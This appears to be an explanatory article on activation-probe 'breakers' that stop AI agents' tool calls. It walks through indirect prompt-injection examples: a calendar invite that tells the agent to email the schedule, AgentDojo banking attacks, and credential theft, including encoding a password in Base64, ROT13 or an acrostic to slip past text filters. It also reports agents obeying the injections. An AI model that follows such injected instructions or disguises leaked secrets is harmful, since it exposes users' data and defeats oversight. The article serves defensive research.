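# Activation monitors that halt an AI agent's tool calls before they run

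## How an agent issues a tool call and where a monitor can interrupt it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to send an email, delete a file or run a command, and ordinary code carries it out. An activation breaker is a safety device that can stop a tool call before it runs. It uses a small classifier, the activation probe, to read the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes or writes text. If the probe detects signs of danger in those numbers, the surrounding software blocks the call. Most attempts to connect a probe to an agent's actions date from 2026.

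The evidence for these monitors varies in strength. Some experiments show only that a probe can use a signal inside the model to tell attacked conversations from clean ones. Others show that the signal predicts what the agent will do next. A few test whether acting on the signal prevents harm without stopping too much legitimate work. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that some probes ranked dangerous cases well but still made poor alarms.

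### One tool call from start to finish

An office worker might ask an agent that manages her email and calendar how many appointments she has on Thursday. The application sends the model her question with a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model replies with a call to the calendar tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application queries the calendar and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model can read when it writes.

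Suppose one appointment came from an outside invitation, and its description includes a line telling the assistant to email the week's schedule to an unfamiliar address. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent retrieves. The attacker has no access to the user's request or the model, and relies on the fact that the model does not reliably separate text to read from instructions to follow. *INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formal description of the attack on tool-using agents and found that an agent built on GPT-4, then a leading model, obeyed the injected instructions in 24% of test cases.

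The model now processes the longer context as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its output one token at a time. Each forward pass, or run through the whole network, produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and starts the next pass. The first pass after the calendar result covers all the new text at once. Later passes cover only the token just written, because the software caches the earlier computation. If the model follows the injected instructions, it writes the tool name, send_email, then the attacker's address, then the body of the message.

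The application receives the call in pieces. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a stream of argument fragments followed by an event that marks the call as complete. Until that event, the arguments are unfinished JSON, a text format for structured data, and there is normally nothing to run. The application then parses the text, finds the function with the matching name and passes it the arguments. This last step is called dispatch, and a call to send an email sends nothing until then.

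A single response can contain several calls, so the breaker needs a rule for whether to block the rest when one is bad. The application also does not dispatch every call. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, usually before the application receives the response, so only Anthropic can put a breaker in front of those tools.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop in two lines:

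H_t = (T_u, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1})

A_t ~ π(· | H_t)

The context at step t, H_t, contains the user's task T_u, the agent's earlier actions A, and the observations O that its tools returned. The model π assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the software samples one. An injection changes an observation and therefore the next context, which may change the next action.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes exposure, which is having injected content in the context, from commitment, which is the model's own subsequent unsafe tool call. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran six open models against one injection template, and the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs. A monitor that fired on exposure alone would have interrupted at least seven harmless continuations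 for every three harmful ones. Exposure and commitment may also arise at different times inside the model. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) detected the presence of an attack from the first layer, while compliance emerged over several generated steps.

### What the probe reads

A language model is a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model in both Sinha's main experiments and Gao's agent experiments, has 28. For each token the network carries a running vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it:

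h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (what layer ℓ adds)

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Part of what each layer adds comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The activation at the last token of a long context can therefore contain some information from a calendar entry hundreds of tokens earlier. After the final layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

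The standard probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

stop if score > τ

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The weights w come from logistic regression on labeled activations, for instance from runs in which the agent obeyed an injection and runs in which it did not. The operator chooses the threshold τ after training. A linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) had 5,377 parameters, one weight for each of the 5,376 numbers in the activation plus the constant. On a test set of harmful and harmless prompts, it scored 86.86, while a small neural network with 1.38 million parameters scored 88.20 using the same activations.

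An even simpler method skips the regression. The developer averages the activations from hijacked runs, averages those from normal runs and subtracts one from the other, which leaves a direction v pointing from normal to hijacked. A new activation gets a score for how closely it points the same way:

cos(h, v) = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and the breaker again stops the agent when the result exceeds a threshold. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) call such a vector a "danger direction" in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* and test it alongside a logistic probe. Computing the averages still requires labelled runs. Regression can learn small weights for numbers in the activation that vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the attack, but this method can't discount them.

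Whichever formula a developer uses, it needs a token to read from. Three positions recur in the research:

- The tool-result position covers the tokens where text returned by a tool enters the context. Zhu and colleagues call it the "tool-input position", a confusing name, since the text in question is a tool's output.
- The last token before the reply comes after the model has read everything and before it has written anything. Kale and Vishwanath read their probes here, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) does the same with an exposure probe.
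- The function-call position covers the tokens where the model commits to a tool and writes the call.

A developer can also average over many tokens, or add extra tokens to read from. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) appends a short classification instruction to a temporary copy of the model's cache, reads the activation there and then discards the addition, so the conversation continues unchanged.

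The earlier a monitor reads the model's activations, the more of the agent's behavior it has to predict. Software usually samples each token with some randomness, so the same situation can lead to different actions. Gao ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent up to ten times on each of a set of attacked tasks. In 31 of the 82 cases that reached the monitoring point, the agent carried out the injection on some attempts but not others. At the tool-result position, even a perfect probe could only estimate the probability that the agent would carry out the injection. At the function-call position, the model has already written part of its response, so the probe has less to predict.

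### Three places to stop

A breaker can stop a tool call at three points: during a forward pass, before the model produces its next token; between one token and the next; or after the model has written the whole call but before the application dispatches it. It rarely needs to interrupt the calculation inside the network, even when it is described as something that "halts the action mid-computation."

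If a probe reads layer 20 of 28 and the score exceeds τ, the software can stop inside the pass by abandoning the remaining eight layers. This saves 8/28 of a pass, or 29%. Gao measured about 26 milliseconds for a pass of the Qwen model, so the saving is roughly 7 milliseconds. Letting the pass finish and not starting another would take only those 7 milliseconds longer, because both stops avoid every later token. An abort during the first pass over a fresh tool result skips the upper layers for all the new tokens at once, which can save more work, but still only a fraction of one pass. Batching also makes it harder to stop inside a pass, because servers usually process requests from many users together and the rest of the batch must run to the top layer anyway.

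Stopping between tokens is easier to build because the software already regains control there to pick the next token. It can also save time when the score rises early. Sinha capped the model's replies at 80 tokens, which take about two seconds at 26 milliseconds per token, and a breaker that fires on the first token avoids nearly all of that. But scoring every token gives the breaker many chances to fire by mistake, so even a tolerable error rate per token can add up to too many false alarms per task.

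A breaker that waits until the call is complete doesn't save any token generation, but it can use the tool name and every argument in its decision. The application holds the finished call, checks the scores from the forward passes that produced it, and then dispatches or refuses the call.

All three can prevent the email from leaving, because the tokens a model generates change nothing outside it until a program acts on them. As long as the application does not execute parts of a call before the whole call arrives, stopping at layer 20 blocks the attacker just as well as stopping immediately before dispatch. The options differ in how much compute the operator avoids using and what information is available when the decision is made. The call can also be stopped later than the point where the activations are read. For example, a probe can score the calendar result as the model reads it, and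 the application can hold that score until a call to send_email appears.

Prevention requires dispatch to wait for the monitor's score, and a synchronous gate enforces that wait. An asynchronous monitor scores the same activations alongside the agent or afterwards. It can raise an alert, end the session or suspend an account, but the agent may already have sent the email. Gates delay every action, and each false alarm interrupts the agent, so many designs use a cascade, in which a first check that needs little compute selects what a more compute-intensive check examines. In the design that Kale and Vishwanath study, the probe passes suspicious tool outputs to a second check, such as another language model, and blocks nothing itself. The second check takes on the order of a second per item. This cascade is a gate only if the agent must wait for the second check's result.

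A guard that runs at the wrong point can be too late to stop a harmful tool call. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) puts a separate guard before each new call to the model, where it examines the updated conversation. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, this cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 20.82% to 0.40%, excluding denial-of-service attacks. But the guard runs after a tool has returned its result, so it cannot undo what that tool did.

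Zhu and colleagues call their detector a "circuit breaker", which is also the name of a training method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2024. That method, representation rerouting, changes the model's weights so that harmful internal states no longer lead to harmful output. An activation breaker instead stops the agent from outside the model, without changing the weights.

### AgentDojo and the measures of success

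Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and file storage; a Slack team chat; a travel agency; and a bank. Each holds dummy data that tools can read and change. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code from the user's inbox to an outside address. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 cases: 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

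In each test case, the benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it and where the agent will find it while doing the user's task. Fixed code then checks the state of the simulated world. For example, if the forbidden email is in the outbox, the attack succeeded, regardless of what the agent wrote about its intentions. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed code over a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

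AgentDojo reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without adversarial side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

A breaker needs all three, since one that refused every call would bring attack success to zero and utility down with it.

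Studies of probes more often report how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Say that three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. With τ at 0.6 the probe flags two of the three harmful cases, a true-positive rate of 67%, and neither harmless one, a false-positive rate of zero. Lowering τ to 0.3 catches the third harmful case and produces a false alarm on one of the two harmless ones. AUROC summarises the ranking without choosing any threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

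AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ is the score of a harmless one. The example has six pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, and the harmful case scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.0.

A breaker, though, has to run at one threshold, usually a strict one, because nearly all of an agent's calls are harmless. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often 5%, is therefore a more useful measure. A 5% false-positive rate burdens users very differently depending on whether it counts tokens, calls or tasks. For early detection, Sinha adds lead time, the number of steps between a monitor's first flag and the unsafe action. A lead time of zero means that the monitor's first flag came at the unsafe step itself.

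### What a breaker has to add to a check of the finished call

The finished tool call is readable, which complicates the case for activation breakers. A user who asks about Thursday's appointments does not need send_email, and a one-line rule blocking that tool for such requests would stop the attack without access to the model's internals. Sinha acknowledges that a tool policy trivially catches the call once it is visible.

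The concession is limited, because Sinha counts only attacks that lead the agent to use a tool it should not. He and colleagues distinguish these from data-flow attacks, in which the user did ask for an email and the injection changes only its recipient or contents. A list of permitted tools cannot stop such an attack, because the email tool is permitted. Their own system, AttriGuard, also works from the proposed call and needs no activations. It runs the agent again on a version of the outside text altered to weaken any instructions in it, and blocks calls that the agent does not repeat. Against a fixed set of attacks, AttriGuard reduced the success rate to 0%, but it lowered utility by about 3% and used about twice the tokens. An activation breaker is worth adding only if it improves on checks of this kind as well as on simple rules. It could do so by using less compute, acting earlier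 or drawing on information they lack.

The best-supported advantage of activation probes is that they add little computation, because the model already computes the activations they read. In Gao's measurements, copying one layer's activations added no detectable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight, although these figures leave out the probe's own arithmetic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), simple probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, using a small fraction of the compute. That comparison assumes the operator can get the activations without extra computation, which is true for a company running its own model but not for a developer using someone else's model through an interface that returns only text. Probes also save compute only when they replace a second model, not when they replace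 a simple rule on tool names.

Every stop before dispatch prevents the call equally well, but an earlier warning gives the application more time to respond. It can start a slow second check while the agent is still writing, or strip the injected text and let the agent continue with the user's task. If the first warning comes after the call is finished, the application can do neither and can only refuse the call.

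The weakest claim made for activation monitors is that a probe can detect an intention the text conceals. Gao gives a short argument against it. Let O be everything in the model's input and A the activation. With fixed weights, A is a function of O, so anyone who has O could in principle compute A. Formally, I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means that once O is known, A provides no further information about the outcome Y. This result assumes an unlimited ability to analyze the input, which real classifiers lack. A model with billions of parameters may have worked out something from the text that a small text classifier would miss, and a probe can detect it in the activation. This is a practical advantage, sometimes a large one, but it doesn't give the probe information that is absent from the input.

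A fair test compares the activation probe with a competent classifier that reads the same text at the same moment. In Sinha's comparison, a simple word-frequency model roughly matched the probe at predicting unsafe calls in the kind of cases both had trained on. The case for using activations is stronger when a text monitor lacks some of the model's input, for example because the operator strips sensitive content from the logs before the monitor reads them.

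## A probe on the tool result: the 2026 AgentDojo banking test

In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed a breaker that reads the model's activations at the tool-result position, before the model has written any response to the injected text. In their tests, defences that worked on text alone failed, while a probe on the activations appeared to succeed. At a 5% false-positive rate, the probe flagged between 85.71% and 100% of hijacked runs, depending on which of nine open models was tested. However, they obtained these figures by classifying recorded runs, not by stopping live ones, and their data make it hard to tell whether the probe predicts hijacking or just recognises injected text.

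### The banking scenarios

AgentDojo's simulated bank has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). Zhu and colleagues combined every task with every goal and each of four attack styles, which they call Direct, Ignore Previous, InjecAgent and Stealth. That gives 16 × 9 × 4 = 576 scenarios, 144 for each style.

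In one of the bank's tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. When the agent opens the file, it also reads the attacker's text. Zhu and colleagues' agents follow the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes a short thought, makes a tool call, reads the result and repeats. They count a run as hijacked if the injected text leads the agent to call the tool the attacker wanted. AgentDojo's check is stricter because it depends on the final state of the bank. If the agent sends a transfer to an account other than the one the attacker specified, the run could count as hijacked under Zhu and colleagues' rule but as a failed attack under AgentDojo's.

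The bill task also has a flaw that affects any comparison of attacked and clean runs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the injected text overwrites the payment details, so the agent cannot pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker. Unlike the clean file, the attacked file contains an injected instruction and lacks an account number, and a probe trained on pairs of such files could pick up either difference.

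### Six defences on the text

Zhu and colleagues first tried six defences that need no access to activations. Three change the prompt. A prompt warning tells the model to distrust instructions in tool results, the spotlighting defence marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and the sandwich defence repeats the user's task after the tool result. The other three act on the retrieved text. A keyword filter searches it for suspicious phrases, paraphrasing rewrites it, and an LLM judge classifies it as an attack or not.

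With no defence, Qwen-2.5-14B obeyed the attacker in 97.40% of scenarios, Qwen-3-14B in 81.94% and Mistral-7B in 99.65%. All six defences slightly raised the hijack rate on both Qwen models, to between 98.44% (keyword filter) and 100% (LLM judge) on Qwen-2.5-14B, and between 82.99% (sandwich defence) and 88.72% (spotlighting) on Qwen-3-14B. Of the 18 combinations of model and defence, only the LLM judge on Mistral-7B lowered the rate, to 99.13%, a difference of three runs out of 576.

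Some of these increases are probably noise. With 576 scenarios and a rate near 82%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the sandwich defence's one-point increase could easily be chance. Spotlighting's increase of almost seven points is less likely to be. The keyword filter's failure is odd, because one of the four attack styles, Ignore Previous, is built around a stock phrase that such a filter should catch. Yet when Qwen-3-14B faced these attacks, the hijack rate was 81.94% with the filter and 81.25% without it. Removing the phrase may leave the attacker's request intact, or the filter may have been weak.

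In other experiments with the same benchmark, simple prompts sometimes helped a great deal. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested six models on difficult attacks from the banking and travel suites. Adding a safety reminder to every tool result cut attack success from 47.2% to 18.2% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B. It didn't help the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, where attack success went from 7.7% to 8.5%. The effect of a text defence therefore depends heavily on the model and the wording, and Zhu and colleagues' results don't establish that activations are the only remaining option.

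### From recorded runs to a detector

Zhu and colleagues also looked at how the agents behaved once an attack had worked. The agents carried out malicious instructions almost at once, but their next-token probabilities were unusually spread out while they wrote the malicious call. The measure of this spread is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Zhu and colleagues interpreted the high values as a sign of hesitation between the system prompt and the injected text, so they looked for a signal in the activations. High entropy is weak evidence of such a conflict, since entropy can also be high when there are several ways to phrase an argument or two harmless words that would both fit.

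They built the detector in five steps:

1. They recorded runs of each model with no defence in place and kept those in the expected format, for example runs containing the token that opens a tool call.
2. They sorted the examples into aligned and hijacked ones, and extracted activations from every layer at both the tool-result position and the function-call position.
3. They trained a logistic regression on each layer and used cross-validation to find the best one. Cross-validation trains the classifier on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with a different part held back each time.
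4. At the chosen layer they built two detectors, a logistic probe and a cosine detector based on the "danger direction".
5. They used 80% of the runs for training and 20% for testing.

The table gives the results at the tool-result position. "Caught" is the share of hijacked cases flagged at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Model | Best layer | Probe AUROC | Probe caught | Cosine AUROC | Cosine caught |
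|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 31 | 0.9997 | 100% | 0.8705 | 66.28% |
| Qwen-32B | 53 | 1.0000 | 100% | 0.8379 | 70.11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.9912 | 93.39% | 0.9968 | 96.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 0.9963 | 97.39% | 0.8866 | 63.77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 0.9931 | 97.12% | 0.7594 | 51.19% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5 | 0.9920 | 98.68% | 0.7921 | 36.96% |
| GLM4-9B | 23 | 0.9830 | 87.03% | 0.8601 | 26.13% |
| Gemma3-12B | 5 | 0.8776 | 85.71% | 1.0000 | 100% |
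| Mistral | 2 | 1.0000 | 100% | 0.8560 | 57.89% |

The probe was much more reliable than the cosine method, which caught from 26.13% to 100% of hijacked cases. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because Zhu and colleagues used the same layer for both methods and chose it by how well logistic regression performed there. A danger direction might work better at a different layer. Even so, the cosine method outperformed the probe on two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

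The Gemma result is strange because the danger direction at layer 5 ranked every hijacked case above every aligned one, yet the probe reached an AUROC of only 0.8776 with the same activations. Logistic regression could have learned nearly the same direction, so the probe's lower score suggests overfitting, in which a classifier learns quirks of its training examples that do not recur in the test set. Overfitting is a particular risk here because each activation contains thousands of numbers and each model supplied at most a few hundred attacked runs.

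The best layer also varies between models with no common pattern, from layer 2 in Mistral to layer 53 in Qwen-32B. An operator who changed models would have to search for the best layer again, using new labelled runs.

### Better detection before the call than during it

Zhu and colleagues compared the two reading positions on three models. At a 5% false-positive rate, moving the probe from the function-call position to the tool-result position raised the share of hijacked cases it caught from 53.00% to 97.12% on Qwen3-14B, from 66.96% to 98.68% on LLaMA3-8B and from 86.92% to 100% on Qwen-14B. The same move improved the cosine method on the two Qwen models but lowered its catch rate on LLaMA3-8B from 69.57% to 36.96%.

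The earlier position seems better for a breaker, since it gives both more warning and better detection. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it helps to detect the threat before the corrupted content has fully influenced the agent's internal state. But the result would be surprising if the probe were predicting the agent's action, because less of that action remains to be predicted at the later, function-call position.

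A detector of injected text could easily get worse once the model moves on from reading the text to writing something else. Dong and colleagues found this decline with probes they trained to detect exposure to injected text, whether or not the agent obeyed it. On Qwen3-8B, the best probe near the start of the model's reply reached an AUROC of 0.980 on tasks, attacks and system prompts absent from its training data. The best probe after the model's reasoning reached 0.935, and the best one after the finished tool call reached only 0.794.

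This doesn't prove that Zhu and colleagues' probe works the same way. Activations during a tool call also carry a lot of information about the next piece of JSON, which a linear probe trained on few examples may struggle to separate from signs of hijacking. But exposure could explain the improvement at the earlier position at least as easily as an early view of the agent's decision could.

### Hijacked runs and exposed runs

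A larger problem is that the attacks almost always succeeded. Qwen-2.5-14B followed the attacker's instructions in 561 of its 576 undefended runs, and Mistral-7B did so in 574. A detector that flagged every injected file, without using any information about the model's intentions, would therefore correctly predict whether Mistral would follow the attacker in all but two scenarios.

A test can show that a probe predicts whether an agent will obey an injection only if the aligned examples include many runs in which the agent read the injection and resisted it. Mistral has at most two such runs, so a 20% test set would contain one or none, far too few to measure a 5% false-positive rate. The aligned examples for Mistral must therefore have come mostly from somewhere else.

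Zhu and colleagues' scores support this inference. Besides AUROC, they report AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against the share of hijacked cases caught. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of hijacked cases in the test set, so if 99.65% of the Mistral test cases had been hijacked, it would have scored about 0.997. The cosine method scored 0.8791 while ranking cases far better than chance, so aligned cases must have made up much more than 0.35% of the test set. The extra aligned cases most likely came from runs, or steps within runs, that contained no injected text. A probe could separate those from hijacked runs perfectly just by detecting the attack.

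Qwen-3-14B would allow a better test, because it resisted in 104 scenarios. A probe trained and tested only on attacked runs of this model would have had to distinguish obedience from resistance. It could still have done this partly by recognizing the style of attack, since the model obeyed 93.06% of Stealth attacks and 68.06% of InjecAgent attacks. Scoring each run by its attack style alone, using the hijack rates that Zhu and colleagues report, gives an AUROC of about 0.67. Only a clearly higher AUROC would show that the probe had detected something about the model's decision.

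Dong and colleagues make a related criticism of Zhu and colleagues' experiment. They say it classifies outcomes after the fact on a relatively small dataset, does not separate exposure to an attack from compliance with it, and does not test the probe on strictly held-out settings. When they trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed, AUROC on their held-out sets was between 0.825 and 0.891. Zhu and colleagues report 0.9963 for the same model. The gap has several possible causes because the two experiments use different tasks, attacks and reading positions, but we would expect a gap in this direction if the higher score partly reflects exposure.

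Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, compared 96 AgentDojo runs in which the agent obeyed an injection with 96 in which it resisted, so every run contained an injection. They scored each run along a direction that separates instructions from data in the model's activations. The score's AUROC was close to chance at layers 4 to 8, 0.817 at layer 12, 0.727 at layers 16 to 20 and highest at layer 24, at 0.835. They had fitted the direction to a different task and did not retrain it on outcomes, so a probe trained on them might do better. Still, the near-chance result in the early layers fits poorly with the best layers for Mistral, Qwen3-4B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma3-12B, which were all between 2 and 5.

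Qwen3-4B allows a more direct comparison. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* used 300 test queries to attack a simulated customer-service agent and intervened on the model's activations at each layer to see whether its response changed. Interventions before layer 19 almost never switched the model between complying and resisting, and the effect peaked at layer 24. Zhu and colleagues' best layer for this model was 4, well before that point. The customer-service attacks came straight from the user instead of through a tool, so the depths may not carry over exactly to the banking agent. An early layer can also hold clues that help predict compliance without controlling it, such as the wording of the attack. Even so, a probe at layer 4 can detect an attack but is unlikely to find a decision to obey it.

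A tool result's position in the conversation and its length could give the probe another shortcut. Injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool result longer. Kale and Vishwanath reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual exposure-detection test using only position and length, with no access to the model. Zhu and colleagues describe their trajectories as paired, which could remove some of these cues if the pairs match step for step. A baseline that uses only length and position would show how much of the signal remains.

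### A breaker that never ran

Zhu and colleagues write that their breaker "successfully identifies and intercepts unauthorized actions". Their experiment supports the claim that it identifies them, with the reservations above, but did not test interception. They collected the runs first and classified the activations afterwards, so every malicious call in the dataset had already gone through before the probe scored it. Their appendix defines eight metrics, including the hijack rate and the share of user tasks completed, but they don't report those figures with the breaker switched on. They describe integrating the breaker with existing safety systems as future work.

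Interception is still plausible, since the software could hold the tool call after an alarm. A live test would need to repeat the 576 scenarios with the breaker running, and also run clean versions of the 16 user tasks several times each to count false stops. It would also need to specify what happens after an alarm. Ending the run would stop the attack but leave the user's bill unpaid. If the software instead removes the suspicious text and continues, the agent may still finish the task, provided the injection has not overwritten the account number.

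A detector can greatly reduce how many of the user's tasks an agent completes. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, GPT-4o completed 78.24% of banking tasks under attack with no defence, 34.49% with a prompt-injection detector, and 82.18% with spotlighting. That detector is different from this probe, and the figures don't measure how many attacks each defence stopped, but they show why a high detection rate can't replace a measurement of the user's completed tasks.

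The probe may detect only that the agent has been exposed to an injection, which matters more for models that rarely obey one. In these scenarios, a breaker that fired on every injection would interrupt only 15 runs in which Qwen-2.5-14B would not have obeyed. Dong and colleagues' banking runs used a wider mix of attack wordings and system prompts. When an injection appeared in those runs, Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's goal 42.9% of the time, while GLM-5.2, a far larger open model, did so 1.7% of the time. For every attack it prevented on GLM-5.2, the same breaker would interrupt about 58 runs that the model would have handled safely.

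## A probe for credential theft that fires before the first output token

An attacker who can plant instructions in an agent's context may use them to steal a password. Agents often hold passwords and API keys, which are strings that let a program use a service, in the same context as web pages and emails from outsiders. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) proposes a probe called Causal Information Flow Tracking (CIFT), which reads the model's activations once it has processed the whole prompt. If the activations suggest that someone is steering the model into revealing a credential, the software stops the model before it outputs its first token.

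On Qwen-7B, CIFT reached an AUROC of 0.998 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. These figures measure detection, as in Zhu and colleagues' banking test. They show how well CIFT separates prompts that seek a credential from other prompts, regardless of whether the model would have revealed the credential.

### Why the probe cannot read the password's own tokens

Suppose an agent's system prompt contains the password "swordfish", and a web page that the agent retrieves later tells it to reveal the password. It might seem natural to read the activations at the password's tokens, but they contain no trace of the attack. Models such as Qwen are causal, which means that attention only brings in information from earlier tokens. The activation at token i and layer ℓ therefore depends on the text up to that token and on nothing after it:

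h_ℓ(i) = f_ℓ(x_1, …, x_i)

If the password is at tokens 40 to 43 and the web page begins at token 900, the activations at tokens 40 to 43 are the same whether the page is malicious or harmless. A probe on those tokens would give both versions the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

CIFT instead reads the final prompt token and the first decision position, where the model is about to choose how its reply begins. Both come after the password and the attacker's instruction to reveal it, so attention can combine information from the two. These positions also work when the attack comes first, for example when the agent reads a malicious page and then opens a file containing a key. In that case the key's tokens could carry some information about the attack, but an operator can't count on attacks arriving first.

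In the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Chauhan and Revankar instead write that CIFT monitors activations "at credential positions", but they report the same AUROC of 0.998. When the credential comes before the attack, a probe there could reach that score only if the clean and attacked prompts already differed before the attack began. It would then be detecting how the test was built, so only the design that reads activations after the attack can work.

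### Measuring distance from ordinary prompts

The software attaches hooks, small functions that copy a layer's output during the forward pass, to the last quarter of the model's layers. A quarter of Qwen-7B's 28 layers is seven, but CIFT monitors eight, which fits a count from layer 21 to layer 28 inclusive. Each activation has 3,584 numbers in the version of the model that *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses in a related system.

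At each monitored layer, CIFT measures how far the activation h lies from a baseline built from 500 benign prompts. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d_ℓ(h) = √[(h − μ_ℓ)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (h − μ_ℓ)]

Here μ_ℓ is the average benign activation at layer ℓ, and Σ_ℓ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies across the benign prompts and how the numbers vary together. A deviation adds more to the distance when it occurs in a number that is normally stable.

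A full covariance matrix for 3,584 numbers has about 6.4 million distinct entries. Five hundred prompts cannot determine them. In most directions the sample shows no variation at all, and the formula would have to divide by zero. Chauhan and Revankar therefore use a diagonal covariance, which keeps the variance of each number and ignores all the relationships between them:

d_ℓ(h) = √[Σ_j (h_j − μ_j)² / σ_j²]

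This needs only 3,584 variances, but it ignores correlations. If two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, they tend to rise and fall together, so the point (2, 2) is fairly ordinary and (2, −2) is very unusual. The full formula gives these points distances of 2.1 and 8.9, while the diagonal formula gives 2.8 for both.

Other detectors keep some of the correlations. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, reduces the activations to the few directions in which they vary most, then stabilises the covariance estimate by shrinking it toward a simpler matrix. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also tried measuring distance only along the main directions of variation.

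Mahalanobis distance has a good record of detecting unusual activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a benchmark of seven kinds of model misbehavior on which it was the strongest baseline overall. However, it assumes that normal data form a single cluster, and *Rainproof* (2022) showed that this assumption fails for text generation, where normal activations form several clusters. An agent that handles calendars, code and invoices may have the same problem. The average of its benign prompts could fall between the clusters, where no real prompt lies.

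CIFT gives the layers learned weights and passes the result to a small neural network with 9,473 parameters, which produces the final score. That count matches a network with eight inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output, so the network probably receives one number per monitored layer. If so, those numbers measure how unusual the prompt is at each layer but not in what way, and a strange but harmless request could look much like a theft.

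Late layers were more predictive than early ones. Chauhan and Revankar replaced the activations at the highest-weighted layers with average values and measured how the model's credential output changed. They treat the results as evidence of a useful signal and do not claim to fully explain how the model retrieves a credential.

### Results on Qwen-7B

Chauhan and Revankar compared CIFT with four detectors that read the model's generated text. Substring search looks for the exact credential, and fuzzy matching allows small changes. The semantic detector compares meanings, and Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify unsafe text. F1 combines precision and the share of attacks caught into one score with a maximum of 1.

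| Method | AUROC | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring search | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Fuzzy matching | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Semantic comparison | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| Llama Guard | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
| CIFT | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

Text filters do badly partly because a model can disguise what it reveals. A filter that searches for "swordfish" will miss "c3dvcmRmaXNo", the same word in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. It will also miss "fjbeqsvfu", the word in ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The attacker can reverse either in seconds. A developer can add a decoder for each known scheme, but the attacker can ask for the password backwards, one letter per line, or hidden in the first letters of a poem.

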